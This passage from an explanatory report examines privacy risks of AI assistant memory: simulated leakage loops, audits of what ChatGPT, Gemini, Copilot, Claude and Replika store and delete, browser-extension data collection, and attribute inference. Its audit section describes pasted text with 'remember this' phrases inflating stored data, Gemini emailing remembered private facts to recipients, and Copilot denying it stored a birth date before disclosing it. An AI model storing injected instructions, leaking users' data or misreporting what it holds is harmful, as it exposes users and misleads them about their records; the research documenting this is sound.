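Memory increased leakage by about six percentage points on average, and by nearly eight when a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, read the same records. But more than half of the attributes leaked even when the assistant never looked at its record. Some of those correct guesses needed little evidence, since most Americans are citizens and have health insurance. Still, most of the leakage came from the existence of a record, which matters because a provider may keep conversations after a user switches memory off.

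The gap also took time to appear. With Qwen, memory lowered leakage for up to about the first half of the 80 sessions. Users of an assistant with memory wrote about 13% fewer words, so their records grew more slowly at first. This may be why a five-day experiment with real people found so little.

### How the loop works

Kaneko and colleagues trace the extra leakage to a loop between the assistant's replies and its record. It might work like this for Nora:

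1. In January she asks for dinner recipes for one. The assistant's summary notes that she cooks for one, which is only a hint about her household.
2. In March she asks how to cut her heating bill, and the assistant begins, "Since you live alone, you could heat just one room."
3. She replies, "Yes, and I'm renting, so I can't change the boiler." If the remark seemed beside the point, she might ignore it and ask her next question.
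4. The new summary says that she lives alone and rents. Even if she had ignored the remark, the summary might still say that she lives alone. The assistant can now use these facts in later replies.

The assistant often does this without stating the fact. It may *presuppose* the fact by giving advice that only makes sense if the fact is true. For example, a list of school holiday activities presupposes that the user has children.

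The timing of the disclosures supports this explanation. In the first session, when the memory was empty, users stated an attribute's value in about 14% of their messages in both conditions. In later sessions, their opening messages, written before the assistant replied, were also about equally revealing in both conditions. The difference appeared only after the assistant replied, when users stated a value in 18.5% of their messages with memory and 12.1% without. More than a third of the replies from assistants with memory mentioned an attribute that could have come only from an earlier session.

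Memory mostly led users to state outright the attributes they had only hinted at before. They did this about twice as often with memory (1.5 times per 100 messages) as without it (0.7). For attributes they had never hinted at, memory made almost no difference. The assistants with memory asked fewer open questions, so the extra disclosure did not come from interviewing users.

To test whether the mentions caused the disclosures, the researchers took replies that mentioned an attribute, edited the mentions out, and had the simulated user answer again. The share of answers that stated or confirmed an attribute fell from 20.3% to 16.8%. It fell to 15.9% when the assistant rewrote its reply without memory, so removing the mentions alone produced most of that drop.

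They then removed all mentions of some attributes for ten sessions in a row. This prevented 21 first disclosures per 1,000 attributes, compared with about 9 expected if each mention affected only the next message. Each disclosure apparently gave the assistant more to mention later, which led to further disclosures.

### Why correcting or refusing doesn't help much

If the assistant tells Nora that she lives alone and she answers that she lives with her partner, her correction also discloses the truth. If she doesn't correct the mistake, the assistant may keep it. In the simulation, users left about two thirds of the wrong values carried over from earlier sessions unchallenged, neither correcting them nor refusing to discuss them. The assistant recorded 65% of those values again, and made the same wrong guess at the next check in 46% of cases.

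Refusing to discuss a subject can also reveal information about a user. Kaneko and colleagues examined refusals in a version of the simulation where users had instructions not to state their attributes. Users without health insurance declined to discuss insurance in 21% of cases, against 7% for insured users. After a refusal, the model's correct guesses rose from 27% to 41% for uninsured users but fell from 90% to 71% for insured users, because it mistook more of them for uninsured.

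The refusal results are the least certain part of the study. Claude chose when to refuse, so the pattern reflects its idea of what people find embarrassing. Real people may refuse for other reasons, or may be equally reluctant to discuss insurance whether or not they have it.

The paper's conclusion that users cannot leave the loop on their own applies only to what they can do by replying, because the simulated users could not turn memory off, delete an entry or open a temporary chat. Real users have such controls, but they would first have to notice that a passing remark about their household had been saved.

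### Changing what the assistant says

The provider can weaken the loop by adding a short passage to the assistant's instructions. In the version Kaneko and colleagues tested, the assistant may use what the user has asked for, tried or preferred in the past, but it must not state, presuppose or ask the user to confirm any of the listed personal attributes unless the user brings it up in the current conversation.

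They compared this with removing personal details either from the user's messages before the assistant saw them or from the summaries before the software stored them. Claude rated the replies from 1 to 5 for helpfulness and for coherence, meaning how well they fitted what the user had said in earlier sessions. The figures are averages for the two models with public weights.

| Condition | Leakage | Helpfulness | Coherence |
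|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 53% | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Memory | 58% | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Memory, details removed from messages | 49% | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Memory, details removed from summaries | 51% | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Memory, with the added instruction | 53% | 4.3 | 4.2 |

The instruction removed the extra leakage and kept most of the benefit of memory. Removing details reduced leakage further but eliminated most or nearly all of the gain in coherence.

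The instruction also worked with two other memory designs, one that updates a list of facts and one that retrieves only the five most relevant summaries. Without the instruction, retrieval had the smallest leakage gap, probably because the assistant saw less of the user's past. The instruction was less reliable against Kimi K3, one of the stronger models that the researchers used to read the records. When Kimi K3 read Qwen's records, leakage fell only from 62% to 58%, which was not statistically significant.

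The instruction stops the assistant from adding to the record through its own remarks, but it doesn't erase anything, so the facts that users volunteer stay there. Users also have no easy way to check whether a provider has adopted such a rule.

### Do real people behave like the simulated ones?

The simulated users may have disclosed too readily. Each had instructions that listed all 24 attributes and forbade contradicting them. A real person might lie, lose patience or not think about their citizenship when asking about a boiler.

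Kaneko and colleagues ran a pilot with eight people, who each had 30 conversations with an assistant about matters in their own lives. The researchers switched memory on or off every five sessions and asked participants not to state any of eight attributes directly. For every participant, more of the model's first correct guesses of these attributes came while memory was on, with a group total of 31 compared with 7 while it was off. For seven of the eight, the model correctly guessed at least one attribute they did not remember stating.

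The eight participants also left about 80% of the attributes the assistant mentioned without confirmation, correction or refusal. Eight people are too few to estimate the size of the effect, and they had been told not to disclose, which is not how people normally use an assistant. But the direction of the effect was the same for all eight, which would be unlikely by chance, and it matches the simulation.

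People who use companion apps have longer experience with memory. Chiu and Foote (2026) interviewed 15 users of apps such as Replika and Character.AI in early 2025. Many had started with basic facts and shared more as the companion came to seem more human. One reason was that it recalled earlier conversations, which made them feel that someone was listening. Some told it more than they had intended, and one said it was easy to "overshare, especially by mistake".

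Several users of AI companions worried more about the company losing their conversations than about it collecting too much. They saw the shared history as the basis of the relationship, so it would be a loss if the companion forgot them. This gives people a reason to keep adding to the record, apart from getting better answers.

Several participants still used false names, and others withheld photographs or used a separate email address. These habits make it harder to link a history to a person, but they do little to limit what the history contains. One participant was more guarded with ChatGPT, which felt like a "very intelligent box" rather than a person. Chiu and Foote mainly looked for people who had confided in a companion, so their interviews can't show how common any of this is. Participants may also be wrong about why they opened up.

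### The case for being remembered

When an assistant remembers, users don't have to explain themselves again each time. Nora could ask for a second letter to her employer without describing her illness again. The simulation partly supports this argument. Users wrote less when the assistant remembered them, and as a result some of their records revealed less in the early sessions. Repeating a painful fact is also a burden, even if the provider already holds it.

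Memory can also improve the answers. In the simulation, it raised helpfulness from 3.1 to 4.2. Coherence rose more, but that gain is less informative because the coherence score is higher when an assistant uses what the user said earlier, which an assistant without memory can't do. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) cites Zaman and Hoque's work on donated ChatGPT histories as evidence that accumulated context can support effective health advice, particularly for women in places where public healthcare is struggling.

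In the five-day experiment, Akbulut and colleagues found that people rated the chatbot as more useful each day, but their ratings rose no faster when it had memory. This may be because each day had a new topic, so the chatbot had less to reuse than it would during a long illness or a job search. There is little longer-term research to settle this. *Remembering Is Not Enough* notes that studies of AI in mental health rarely follow people up, and that earlier improvements shrank or disappeared in those that did.

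These benefits justify keeping some information, but the assistant can provide them without repeatedly bringing up personal attributes. With the added instruction, it could still remember that Nora prefers short, formal letters and that she had already tried one version. But the instruction would inconvenience people whose attributes matter in almost every request. It covers disability, so someone who uses a wheelchair would have to mention it each time they asked for help planning a trip, which memory should make unnecessary.

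## What do stored memories contain, and can users see and delete them?

### What ChatGPT saved about 65 people

Dash and colleagues found that users had requested only about 4% of the 2,050 memories in 80 donated ChatGPT histories. The system saved the other 96% without being asked. The 4% could be too high, because the search terms included "save" and "store", which also appear in ordinary messages about files and shops. The donors lived mostly in Europe and the United States. Fifteen had no saved memories, so the other 65 averaged about 32 each.

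The researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, label each entry using the GDPR's definitions. The model labeled 28% of entries as containing personal data and 7% as containing special-category data. These shares add up over dozens of entries, so 91% of the 65 people had at least one entry with personal data and 54% had at least one with special-category data. ChatGPT had saved health information about 35% of the group.

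Both shares are rough, because two authors who labelled 100 entries by hand agreed with each other 88% of the time but with the model only 74%. The 28% also reflects a narrow reading of the GDPR's definition, since even "User is learning Python" is arguably personal data if the account is registered to someone's email address. The model mostly picked out names and details of people's economic, social or cultural identity.

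GPT-4o also found psychological information in 52% of entries, and here it agreed with the authors 93% of the time. The category is weak because it covers any reference to a mental state. One entry recorded that a user felt lonely despite having friends and family, but 73% of the psychological entries recorded "desires", which include everyday preferences and goals. Emotions appeared in 14% of the psychological entries, or about 7% of all entries.

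Dash and colleagues report that 84% of memories are grounded in what users said, but the figure actually means that, on average, 84% of the words in an entry appeared somewhere in the user's history. This can overstate grounding, because a long history contains most common words and the comparison text also included earlier memories, which ChatGPT had written. The overlap was 47% when the comparison text was only the message that triggered the entry.

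In a second, more informative test, GPT-4o classified 77% of the memories as things users had said directly or in other words, and another 14% as following logically from what they said. It classified the remaining 9% as having little or no support, although some of those came from uploaded files it had no access to. In one case, a user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana. That guess is harmless, but a similar guess about an illness might not be.

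### OpenAI's rule on sensitive details

When OpenAI introduced memory, *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) described steps to steer ChatGPT away from "proactively remembering sensitive information, like your health details" unless the user explicitly asks. A help page for a later feature, *Your Year with ChatGPT*, still gives the same rule, but the main help page on memory only warns that sensitive information can appear in memory.

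Dash and colleagues see a gap between this policy and practice that users' own requests can't explain. About 144 entries contained special-category data, but users requested only 84 entries of any kind. Even if every request had concerned something sensitive, about 60 sensitive entries would have been stored without a request. Labelling errors could reduce that number, but some entries are clearly sensitive, such as one in Italian recording that the user has rheumatoid arthritis. OpenAI trains the model to follow the policy, but the model doesn't always do so.

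### Twelve thousand more memories

In *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Garimella examined a larger collection of 12,112 memories from 766 users in India, Brazil, Pakistan and elsewhere. GPT-5 labelled the memories, and Garimella calls the analysis a first pass that still needs manual checking. About 65% of the memories held nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a working style. Names appeared in 14.6%, work or financial details in 5.8%, and family details in 3.7%.

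A much smaller group, 84 entries from 46 users, contained the kinds of information that OpenAI has singled out as especially sensitive. One held the username and password for a student's database. Another recorded missed mortgage payments and the threat of foreclosure. There were 23 medical records, some with the names and doses of several psychiatric drugs. This group makes up 0.7% of the collection, compared with the 7% that Dash and colleagues labelled as special-category data. The two figures use different definitions, so a passing mention of a user's religion would count towards the 7% but not the 0.7%.

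Garimella found identifying information about people other than the user in 703 entries, belonging to more than a quarter of the users. The information included children's names and ages, spouses' employers and the behaviour of former partners. These people don't know the entries exist, so they can't ask OpenAI to delete them. If ChatGPT saved Nora's complaint, her manager would be in the same position.

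Garimella also had GPT-5 read each user's entries together. Among the 577 users with at least three entries, it rated 83% at medium risk of being identified from their entries and 2.3% (13 people) at high risk. These ratings are estimates, and no one tested them by trying to identify the users.

Only 0.6% of the entries showed signs that the user had requested them, compared with 4% in the smaller study. Garimella's labels appear to be based on the text of each memory, which seldom shows who asked for it, so 0.6% is probably too low. Still, users in both studies asked for very few of their memories.

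### Rewriting a message before sending it

Dash and colleagues also built a tool, Attribution Shield, that acts before ChatGPT can save anything. It predicts what memory a message might produce, warns the user if the memory would be sensitive, and suggests a more general wording. For example, it changes "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" to "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" The tool runs on language models with public weights. The researchers either trained these models further on about 87 examples from five users or showed them ten examples.

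The researchers tested the rewriting on about 36 messages. GPT-4o judged the new wording more private in 94% of cases for the further-trained models and in all cases for the others. Two of the researchers judged the reply still useful in 87% and 91% of cases.

The test probably overstates how well the tool works. To avoid replaying whole conversations, the researchers chose messages that had produced a memory the first time they were sent. ChatGPT's replies to these messages changed little even when it saw none of the earlier conversation, so the messages didn't depend much on personal context. Nora could have asked for a letter for "an employee signed off for six weeks" and received one just as good. But if she wanted to know whether her new medication was safe for someone her age who takes another drug, leaving out those details would get her a worse answer. The topic of a rewritten message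 also stays in her account, so a question about how to quit cannabis still reveals something about the person who asks it.

### An audit with invented users

Donated histories show what ChatGPT saved, but not whether the page where users review their memories lists everything it saved. To test this, Jarin and colleagues invented two users, each with 83 personal attributes ranging from blood type to criminal record. In June and July 2026 they gave these details to free accounts on ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion app Replika.

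In the main version of the test, the details came up during ordinary tasks such as drafting emails or planning a budget, and the invented users never asked the assistant to remember anything. The researchers then deleted the chat history but kept the memory, and searched for each attribute by reading the memory page, asking "What do you remember about me?", and asking about each attribute separately. An attribute counted as stored if any of these methods revealed it. GPT-4.1 graded the replies, and its labels matched human annotators' labels in 99% of a sample of 500.

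The table gives shares of the 83 attributes. Replika's total is calculated from the published averages.

| Assistant | Stored | Shown on the memory page | Revealed by "What do you remember about me?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 81% | 40% | 31% |
| Gemini | 34% | 0% | 17% |
| Copilot | 40% | 0% | 18% |
| Claude | 31% | 25% | 6% |
| Replika | about 59% | 39% | 42% |

ChatGPT stored 67 of the 83 attributes, including all the financial ones and 91% of those about health. Claude stored the fewest, but they also included every financial attribute. A user who relied on the memory page would have underestimated how much all five assistants retained. Even with Claude, five attributes appeared in its replies but not on the memory page.

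Jarin and colleagues say that visible memory reveals about 20% less than the assistants store, but this is a difference in percentage points. On average, questions about single attributes revealed 42% of the 83 attributes, while the memory pages showed 21%, or half as many.

Users also can't reliably find out what an assistant has stored by asking it. With ChatGPT and Claude, a general question about stored memories revealed less than the memory page did. Copilot denied storing a birth date when the researchers asked directly, then disclosed it in response to a more manipulative prompt.

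### Pasted text and outgoing email

In a second version of the test, the invented users pasted in documents that contained phrases such as "remember this" and asked for help with them. Jarin and colleagues call this stealth memory injection, though it needs no attacker. If Nora pasted in an email from her firm that said "please remember that your sick pay ends in January" and asked for help with a reply, the assistant might treat the phrase as an instruction to itself.

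The phrases made some assistants store much more. Copilot's stored share rose from 40% to 65%, and Claude's rose from 31% to 47%. Claude saved no identifiers, such as email addresses and phone numbers, in the first version but saved half of them in the second. ChatGPT's share rose only from 81% to 84%, since it had already stored most of the information, and Replika's fell.

The researchers also tested whether remembered facts could leave the account by email. They used only Gemini because the other assistants did not send emails on their own during the tests. They counted a fact as leaked if it appeared in the delivered email but not in the conversation that produced the email, which left memory as the only possible source.

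Gemini disclosed the fact in question in 31.9% of attempts. Over repeated attempts, it disclosed 59 of the 83 attributes (71%) to the recipient at least once, including a home address, an immigration status, heavy drinking with blackouts and an emergency procedure after a miscarriage. It rarely disclosed names, document numbers and other identifiers (10%).

This test shows that such a leak is possible but doesn't measure how often it happens. Gemini had its full memory, which the researchers had filled using the pasted documents. They assumed prompts that either were adversarial or triggered disclosure by accident. Leaks could be far rarer when people simply ask Gemini to email a colleague.

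### What remained after deletion

To test deletion, Jarin and colleagues erased both the chats and the memories, waited 48 hours and asked again. The next table shows the share of replies, not attributes, that revealed the right answer when the question was about a single attribute, first after deleting only the chats, then after deleting the memories too. Replika's "about" figures again come from the published averages.

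| Assistant | Ordinary tasks, memory kept | Ordinary tasks, memory deleted | Pasted text, memory kept | Pasted text, memory deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35.0% | 26.7% | 45.5% | 28.3% |
| Gemini | 10.3% | 0.0% | 21.4% | 7.9% |
| Copilot | 24.8% | 23.8% | 33.3% | 1.9% |
| Claude | 10.1% | 0.6% | 19.4% | 5.0% |
| Replika | about 26% | 13.4% | about 21% | 17.8% |

After ordinary tasks, deletion lowered ChatGPT's rate by 8 percentage points, only about a quarter of the original rate. Claude's rate fell by a similar 9.5 points, which was nearly all of it. Gemini's rate was zero, but more manipulative prompts still recovered a fact in 2.9% of replies.

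A correct reply after deletion might be a lucky guess. The researchers gave the invented users unusual details to prevent this, and no assistant is likely to guess that someone has ulcerative colitis, recently had an H-1B work visa approved and is estranged from their parents. ChatGPT revealed facts of this kind. But the 83 attributes also include gender and marital status, which have few possible values, and a rate as low as Claude's 0.6% could be due entirely to guessing. Jarin and colleagues don't describe the simplest check, which would be to ask the same questions in new accounts that had never received the details.

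Slow deletion is another possible explanation. OpenAI allows itself up to 30 days to delete chats and the information it has drawn from them, so a test after two days can't distinguish data that OpenAI will never delete from data still waiting for deletion. Slow deletion could also explain part of the gap between stored and visible memory, which the researchers measured after deleting the chats. They attribute the gap to internal memory that users can't see, but outsiders can't tell such memory from a partly deleted conversation. In either case, someone who clears an account because a relative will use it the next day can't count on the data being gone by then.

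Copilot's results are the hardest to explain, because deletion with the same controls did almost nothing after ordinary tasks but worked almost completely after pasted text. With only two invented users, one failed deletion could produce this difference, so the exact rates and the ranking of the assistants are uncertain. It is much more certain that ChatGPT could still state distinctive facts two days after deletion, since a few clear cases are enough to show this.

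The audit's results may also be out of date. Thurrott, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI began introducing a new memory system in June 2026, starting with paying users in the United States. The audit used free accounts, so it probably tested the older system.

### What each delete button removes

Deleting a fact from ChatGPT takes several steps because OpenAI stores copies in different places. The table draws on OpenAI's help page on memory and its *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*.

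| Action | What it removes | What stays | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a chat | The conversation | Saved memories made from it and files saved separately | Gone from view at once, from OpenAI's systems within 30 days |
| Delete a saved memory | The entry | The chat where the fact came up | Logs may remain for up to 30 days |
| Turn off "Reference chat history" | Information drawn from past chats | The chats and any saved memories | Within 30 days |
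| Choose "Don't mention this again" | Nothing | The chat, file or email with the fact | Not applicable |

OpenAI can keep a deleted chat for longer if security or legal obligations require it, or if it has already separated the chat from the user's account and removed identifying details.

To remove the record of her illness from ChatGPT, Nora would have to delete the note about her leave, the conversation about the letter and, if ChatGPT saved it to her file library, the doctor's certificate. If she had linked her email, she would also need to disconnect it, because the letter is in her sent messages. If she deletes the note but leaves the chat, ChatGPT may get the information about her leave from the chat again.

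Neither page lists what closing an account removes or how quickly. In the EU, Article 17 of the GDPR lets people ask a company to erase their personal data, with some exceptions, and the company normally has a month to tell them what it has done.

Google's documentation described an option to delete all of Gemini's memories, but Jarin and colleagues could not find it, so they deleted the account's activity instead. They also found that several providers' policies leave it unclear how long memories last.

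### Memory summaries

Both OpenAI and Google have since given users a fuller view. ChatGPT's new system includes a *memory summary*, a page of text about the user that they can correct or delete. Google added a Memory summary to Gemini in November 2026. It sorts information into categories such as important relationships, professional background, travel and devices, according to Emirates 24|7's *Google upgrades Gemini with Memory summary* (2026). Officially it is for adults in the United States with a paid plan, though Keverenge reports that it also worked in a browser on a free account elsewhere.

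Gemini's summary directly addresses one of the audit's worst results, which was that Gemini showed users none of what it stored. Ellis (2026), in *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you*, says that people can now check "exactly" what Gemini knows about them in a single window. This claim is stronger than the evidence supports, since Davies (2026), in *Google is upgrading Gemini with Memory summary*, calls the summary a "snapshot view", which could leave things out.

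OpenAI acknowledges on its help page that ChatGPT's summary may omit details that are less relevant or "unsuitable for the summary", as well as details from sources that ChatGPT doesn't display individually. ChatGPT may list sources below a reply, such as an old chat or a connected email, but the list may not include everything that affected the reply.

A summary can therefore prove that an assistant remembers something, but not that it has forgotten it. If Nora finds her medical leave in the summary, she knows that she has something to delete, but even if she doesn't find it, the leave may still be in an old chat that the assistant can search. Repeating the audit's questions about single attributes would show how much the new summaries leave out.

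### Do users know that memory exists?

A memory page only helps people who know to look for it, and there is little evidence on how many do. In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) asked 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States whether they had known about the memory feature and whether they planned to remove anything from it. But the paper is about how personalisation changes a model's answers, and it doesn't report the replies to either question.

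In the histories donated to Dash and colleagues' study, 25 of the 65 people with saved memories had asked ChatGPT at least once to remember or forget something, so they presumably knew that it could. The other 40 may also have known but had no reason to ask.

Since September 2024, ChatGPT has shown a "Memory updated" notice when it saves a memory, with a link to the full list. But OpenAI promises this notice only for saved memories. The newer system also uses past chats to revise its memory in the background, so users who rely on the notice could miss much of what it stores.

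## What can be inferred from browsing history and past answers?

After a user deletes a note about her medical leave, an AI assistant may still be able to infer the leave if the remaining data in her account contains enough clues. Researchers call this *attribute inference*, which means working out a personal fact from what a user wrote or did, even when none of it states the fact directly.

### How weak clues add up

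Most clues are weak on their own. Suppose that 10,000 people use an assistant that can see their browsing, and that 100 of them (1%) have epilepsy. Suppose also that 60 of those 100 look up the rules on driving after a seizure, as do 297 of the other 9,900 (3%), perhaps because a relative has epilepsy. People with epilepsy are 20 times as likely to make this search, but only 60 of the 357 people who make it, or about 17%, have the condition.

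Some people also set a reminder to take a pill twice a day. Suppose that half of the people with epilepsy do this and 5% of everyone else, so that the reminder is 10 times likelier with epilepsy. If the search and the reminder are independent, 30 people with epilepsy and about 15 without it will show both, and the probability rises to about 67%. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer in one line, starting from odds of 1 to 99:

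(1 : 99) × 20 × 10 = 200 : 99, or about 67%

Even with both clues, one in three of the people the software picks out doesn't have epilepsy. With the search alone, five in six don't, which is 297 people wrongly labelled. But requiring both clues makes the software miss more of the people who do have epilepsy, 70 out of 100. These errors matter more to the people wrongly labelled than to an advertiser, who may not mind them. Even with the search alone, 17% of the group have epilepsy, which is 17 times the rate in a random group.

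How common a condition is matters as much as the clues. If one user in ten had the condition, the search alone would raise the probability to 69%, so a common illness such as depression is easier to infer than a rare one.

Multiplying the clues works only if they are independent: both among people with epilepsy and among people without it, those who make the search must be no more likely than others to set the reminder. Suppose the extra clue were instead a visit to the licensing authority's page about seizures. Most people who look up the driving rules will click on that page whether or not they have epilepsy, so the visit adds almost nothing and the probability stays near 17%. Software that treated the visit as independent evidence would greatly overestimate the probability. Such repetition is common in browsing histories, because someone worried about a brother can view thirty pages in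 one evening.

### What an assistant in the browser can read

Some browser assistants are extensions, small programs that people add to a browser such as Chrome. An extension can insert code into every page the user opens, as Vekaria, Canino and colleagues explain in *Big Help or Big Brother?* (2025). That code can read the page and pass its contents to a program running in the background, which can send them to the company's server. This also works on pages that require a login, because the user has already logged in.

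Other companies build the assistant into the browser, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT in Atlas, a browser it launched in October 2025. According to Axios' *What to know about Atlas, OpenAI's new web browser* (2025), users could discuss the open page with ChatGPT in a sidebar, and paying subscribers could have it carry out tasks on websites.

Atlas could also form *browser memories*, notes about what the user had been reading. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas* help page, if the user opted in, OpenAI's servers summarised the pages they visited, and filters were supposed to keep out details such as identity numbers, addresses, medical records and financial information. Adult sites and some other sensitive sites produced no summaries. OpenAI deleted the page contents immediately and the filtered summaries within seven days, but the help page gives no deadline for deleting the memories made from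 them. On newer Macs, users could have the summaries written on their own computer instead.

One of OpenAI's sample memories records that the user regularly browses two sites for speciality tea. No page states that habit, so the software must have inferred it from repeated visits. Axios' *OpenAI's new browser sparks privacy, security concerns* (2025) adds that such memories could help the browser infer that someone is planning a trip or needs household supplies. A filter for medical records would do little to prevent such inferences. If a user spent three evenings reading about long-term sick pay, a memory that the user "is researching sick pay" would contain no medical record, but it would suggest that the user was ill.

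Users could delete browser memories by deleting the browsing history they were based on, or hide individual pages from ChatGPT. Deleting all their chats did not delete the browser memories.

OpenAI scheduled Atlas to stop working on 9 August 2026 and directed users to the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension, according to its *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*. The desktop app's built-in browser is separate from the user's Chrome profile, and OpenAI says ChatGPT asks before using a new website unless the user has chosen a more permissive setting. TechRadar's *I gave ChatGPT access to my mess of open Chrome tabs* reports that the extension can compare information across several open tabs.

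Four days after the planned end of Atlas, OpenAI announced Computer History, which goes further than browser memories did. Android Authority describes it as an optional feature that records what users do on websites and in apps and turns the record into memories and a timeline. Sriram reported in *ChatGPT now remembers the apps you used with 'Computer History'* (2026) that at launch the feature required a Mac and a Pro, Business or Enterprise plan, and was not available in the EU or the UK.

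Google's Gemini in Chrome also reads the open page. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT just got a major upgrade* says OpenAI's Chrome extension is almost identical to Google's, except that it uses a different model.

Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, explained on a podcast why it built its own browser, Comet: "we want to get data even outside the app to better understand you" (quoted in Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT Atlas is a privacy minefield*). He said that many people asked Perplexity only about work, which made it hard to tell what they might want to buy. Their browsing supplies clues about this that their questions leave out.

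### An audit of browser assistants

At the USENIX Security conference in August 2025, Vekaria and colleagues presented an audit of nine assistants that run as Chrome extensions. A longer preprint covers ten assistants and gives results for each. The researchers routed a laptop's traffic through a program that decrypted it, so they could see what each extension sent and where.

The researchers first opened 20 websites with each extension. Ten were public, such as CNN and Wikipedia, and ten were private, including a university health portal, Gmail, Tinder, a bank, Slack and the US tax authority. On each site they asked the extension to summarise the page and then to answer a question about its content.

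Harpa collected the complete page on all 20 sites, although its Chrome store listing said it did not collect user data. Merlin also captured what the researchers typed into forms, including a social security number on the tax site. Several extensions sent records from the health portal to their servers and could then answer questions about the patient's medical history. Some also sent identifiers to trackers such as Google Analytics.

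Two extensions had better designs. Perplexity's sent only the page's address, and its server then fetched the page, so Perplexity never received anything behind a login. Wiseone asked for permission on each new site. None of the ten appeared to collect data while the user just scrolled and clicked, but two, Sider and a small extension called Copilot, started automatically whenever the user ran a web search.

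To test for profiling, the researchers posed as a rich man from southern California, born in the 1980s, who loved horses. They asked each extension five yes-or-no questions about his location, age, gender, wealth and interests, under four conditions. In the first, the extension had no information about him. In the second, they stated the facts outright, for example by typing his date of birth into a search. In the third, they browsed ten web pages that hinted at the facts, and in the fourth, they also asked for summaries of the pages. The table shows how many of the five questions each extension answered with "yes".

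| Extension | No information | Facts stated | Pages browsed | Pages summarised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sider | 2 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Monica | 2 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| ChatGPT for Google | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Copilot | 0 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Harpa | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Merlin | 0 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| MaxAI | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Wiseone | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Perplexity | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TinaMind | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The correct answer was always "yes", so an extension could score well by answering "yes" every time. Sider and Monica answered "yes" to two questions before they had any information, and browsing didn't raise their scores.

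The high scores for stated facts mostly reflect recall, since the researchers had just supplied the answers. Sider, Monica, ChatGPT for Google and Copilot still gave the correct answers in a new tab, which suggests that they kept a profile. Perplexity and TinaMind showed no clear sign of profiling in any condition.

The evidence that assistants infer personal details from the pages is much weaker. Copilot worked out the man's location and his interest in horses from pages it had summarised, but answered "no" to both questions without them. MaxAI got two answers right after browsing but none after summarising the same pages, which looks more like chance. The researchers ran each test only three times and reported the majority answer.

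The audit therefore provides strong evidence about data collection but only weak evidence about inference. It did not cover Atlas, Comet or Gemini in Chrome, so its results may not apply to them.

### Can a browsing history identify someone?

A list of visited sites can be enough to single out one person. Sarah Bird, Ilana Segall and Martin Lopatka of Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, tested this in "Replication: Why We Still Can't Browse in Peace" (2020) with two weeks of data from 52,000 Firefox users. They found 48,919 distinct browsing profiles, 99% of which belonged to only one person.

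A unique profile can show that two anonymous records belong to the same person, though it does not reveal a name. The Mozilla researchers could re-identify about half of users who had visited at least 50 different domains, and more than 80% of those who had visited at least 150. A random guess among thousands of users would almost never be right.

Public information can reveal whose browsing history an anonymous record is. In "De-anonymizing Web Browsing Data with Social Networks" (2017), Jessica Su and colleagues used people's tendency to click on links posted by accounts they follow. They compared the browsing histories of nearly 400 volunteers with public Twitter data and picked out the right account, from among hundreds of millions, for more than 70% of them. The method works only for people who use a social network of this kind.

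OpenAI or Google would rarely need such methods, because Nora is signed in with her email address. The findings matter more if a company removes the names from browsing records and shares them as anonymous.

### Facts worked out from chats

Vekaria and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which a language model inferred private attributes from online posts with 85% accuracy. That figure has no single baseline because the attributes ranged from sex, which random guessing often gets right, to location, which it almost never does. The labels also came from people who had read the same posts, so the test partly measured whether the model agreed with human guesses.

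Zaman and Garimella had better data for checking inferences, because the 1,057 people who donated their ChatGPT histories had stated their own age and country. The researchers removed messages in which users described themselves directly, such as "as a single mother", then asked Llama 3.3, a model with public weights, to infer each person's age bracket, gender and country from the remaining messages.

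The table gives weighted F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and penalise both false alarms and misses. One baseline always predicts the largest group, and the other is a conventional statistical model trained on features of the messages.

| Attribute | Largest group | Statistical model | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

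The model inferred country and gender far better than either baseline, often from the first 5% of a history, but it barely beat the statistical model on age.

The result for country is less surprising than it looks, because the study covered Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, and Brazilians mostly write in Portuguese. The filter also targeted statements about age, gender, family role, religion and ethnicity, so a message that mentioned Lagos or prices in rupees could apparently stay in. The result is just as relevant to privacy, since real histories contain such details too, but it doesn't show that a model can recognise a Nigerian from writing style alone.

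Zaman and Garimella could compare ChatGPT histories with Google and YouTube histories for 212 of the Indian users. ChatGPT histories predicted age best, scoring 0.54 against 0.44 for Google searches; always guessing the largest age bracket would score about 0.22. Google searches predicted gender slightly better than ChatGPT histories (0.90 against 0.88), but 174 of the 212 users were men, so always guessing "man" would score about 0.74.

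YouTube searches predicted religion best, scoring 0.83, while ChatGPT histories scored 0.71. If about 80% of the group were Hindu, as in India overall, always guessing "Hindu" would also score about 0.71. The ChatGPT histories may therefore have revealed very little about religion.

Personality is harder to infer. Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026), in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, trained small language models on 62,090 chats from 668 ChatGPT users to sort people into three levels of each trait. The models beat random guessing in several cases but not all. The most striking result was for extraversion, which they classified 44% more accurately than random guessing in chats about relationships and personal reflection. This gain is relative, so if random guessing was right one time in three, the model was right a little less than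 half the time.

A single conversation can occasionally reveal a great deal. In the most extreme case in their study of mental health conversations, Wang and colleagues found that a model correctly inferred 15 of 21 attributes from the text of one conversation, without trick questions. Someone who obtained Nora's request for a letter could try the same, even if her name had been removed.

### Predicting a person's further answers

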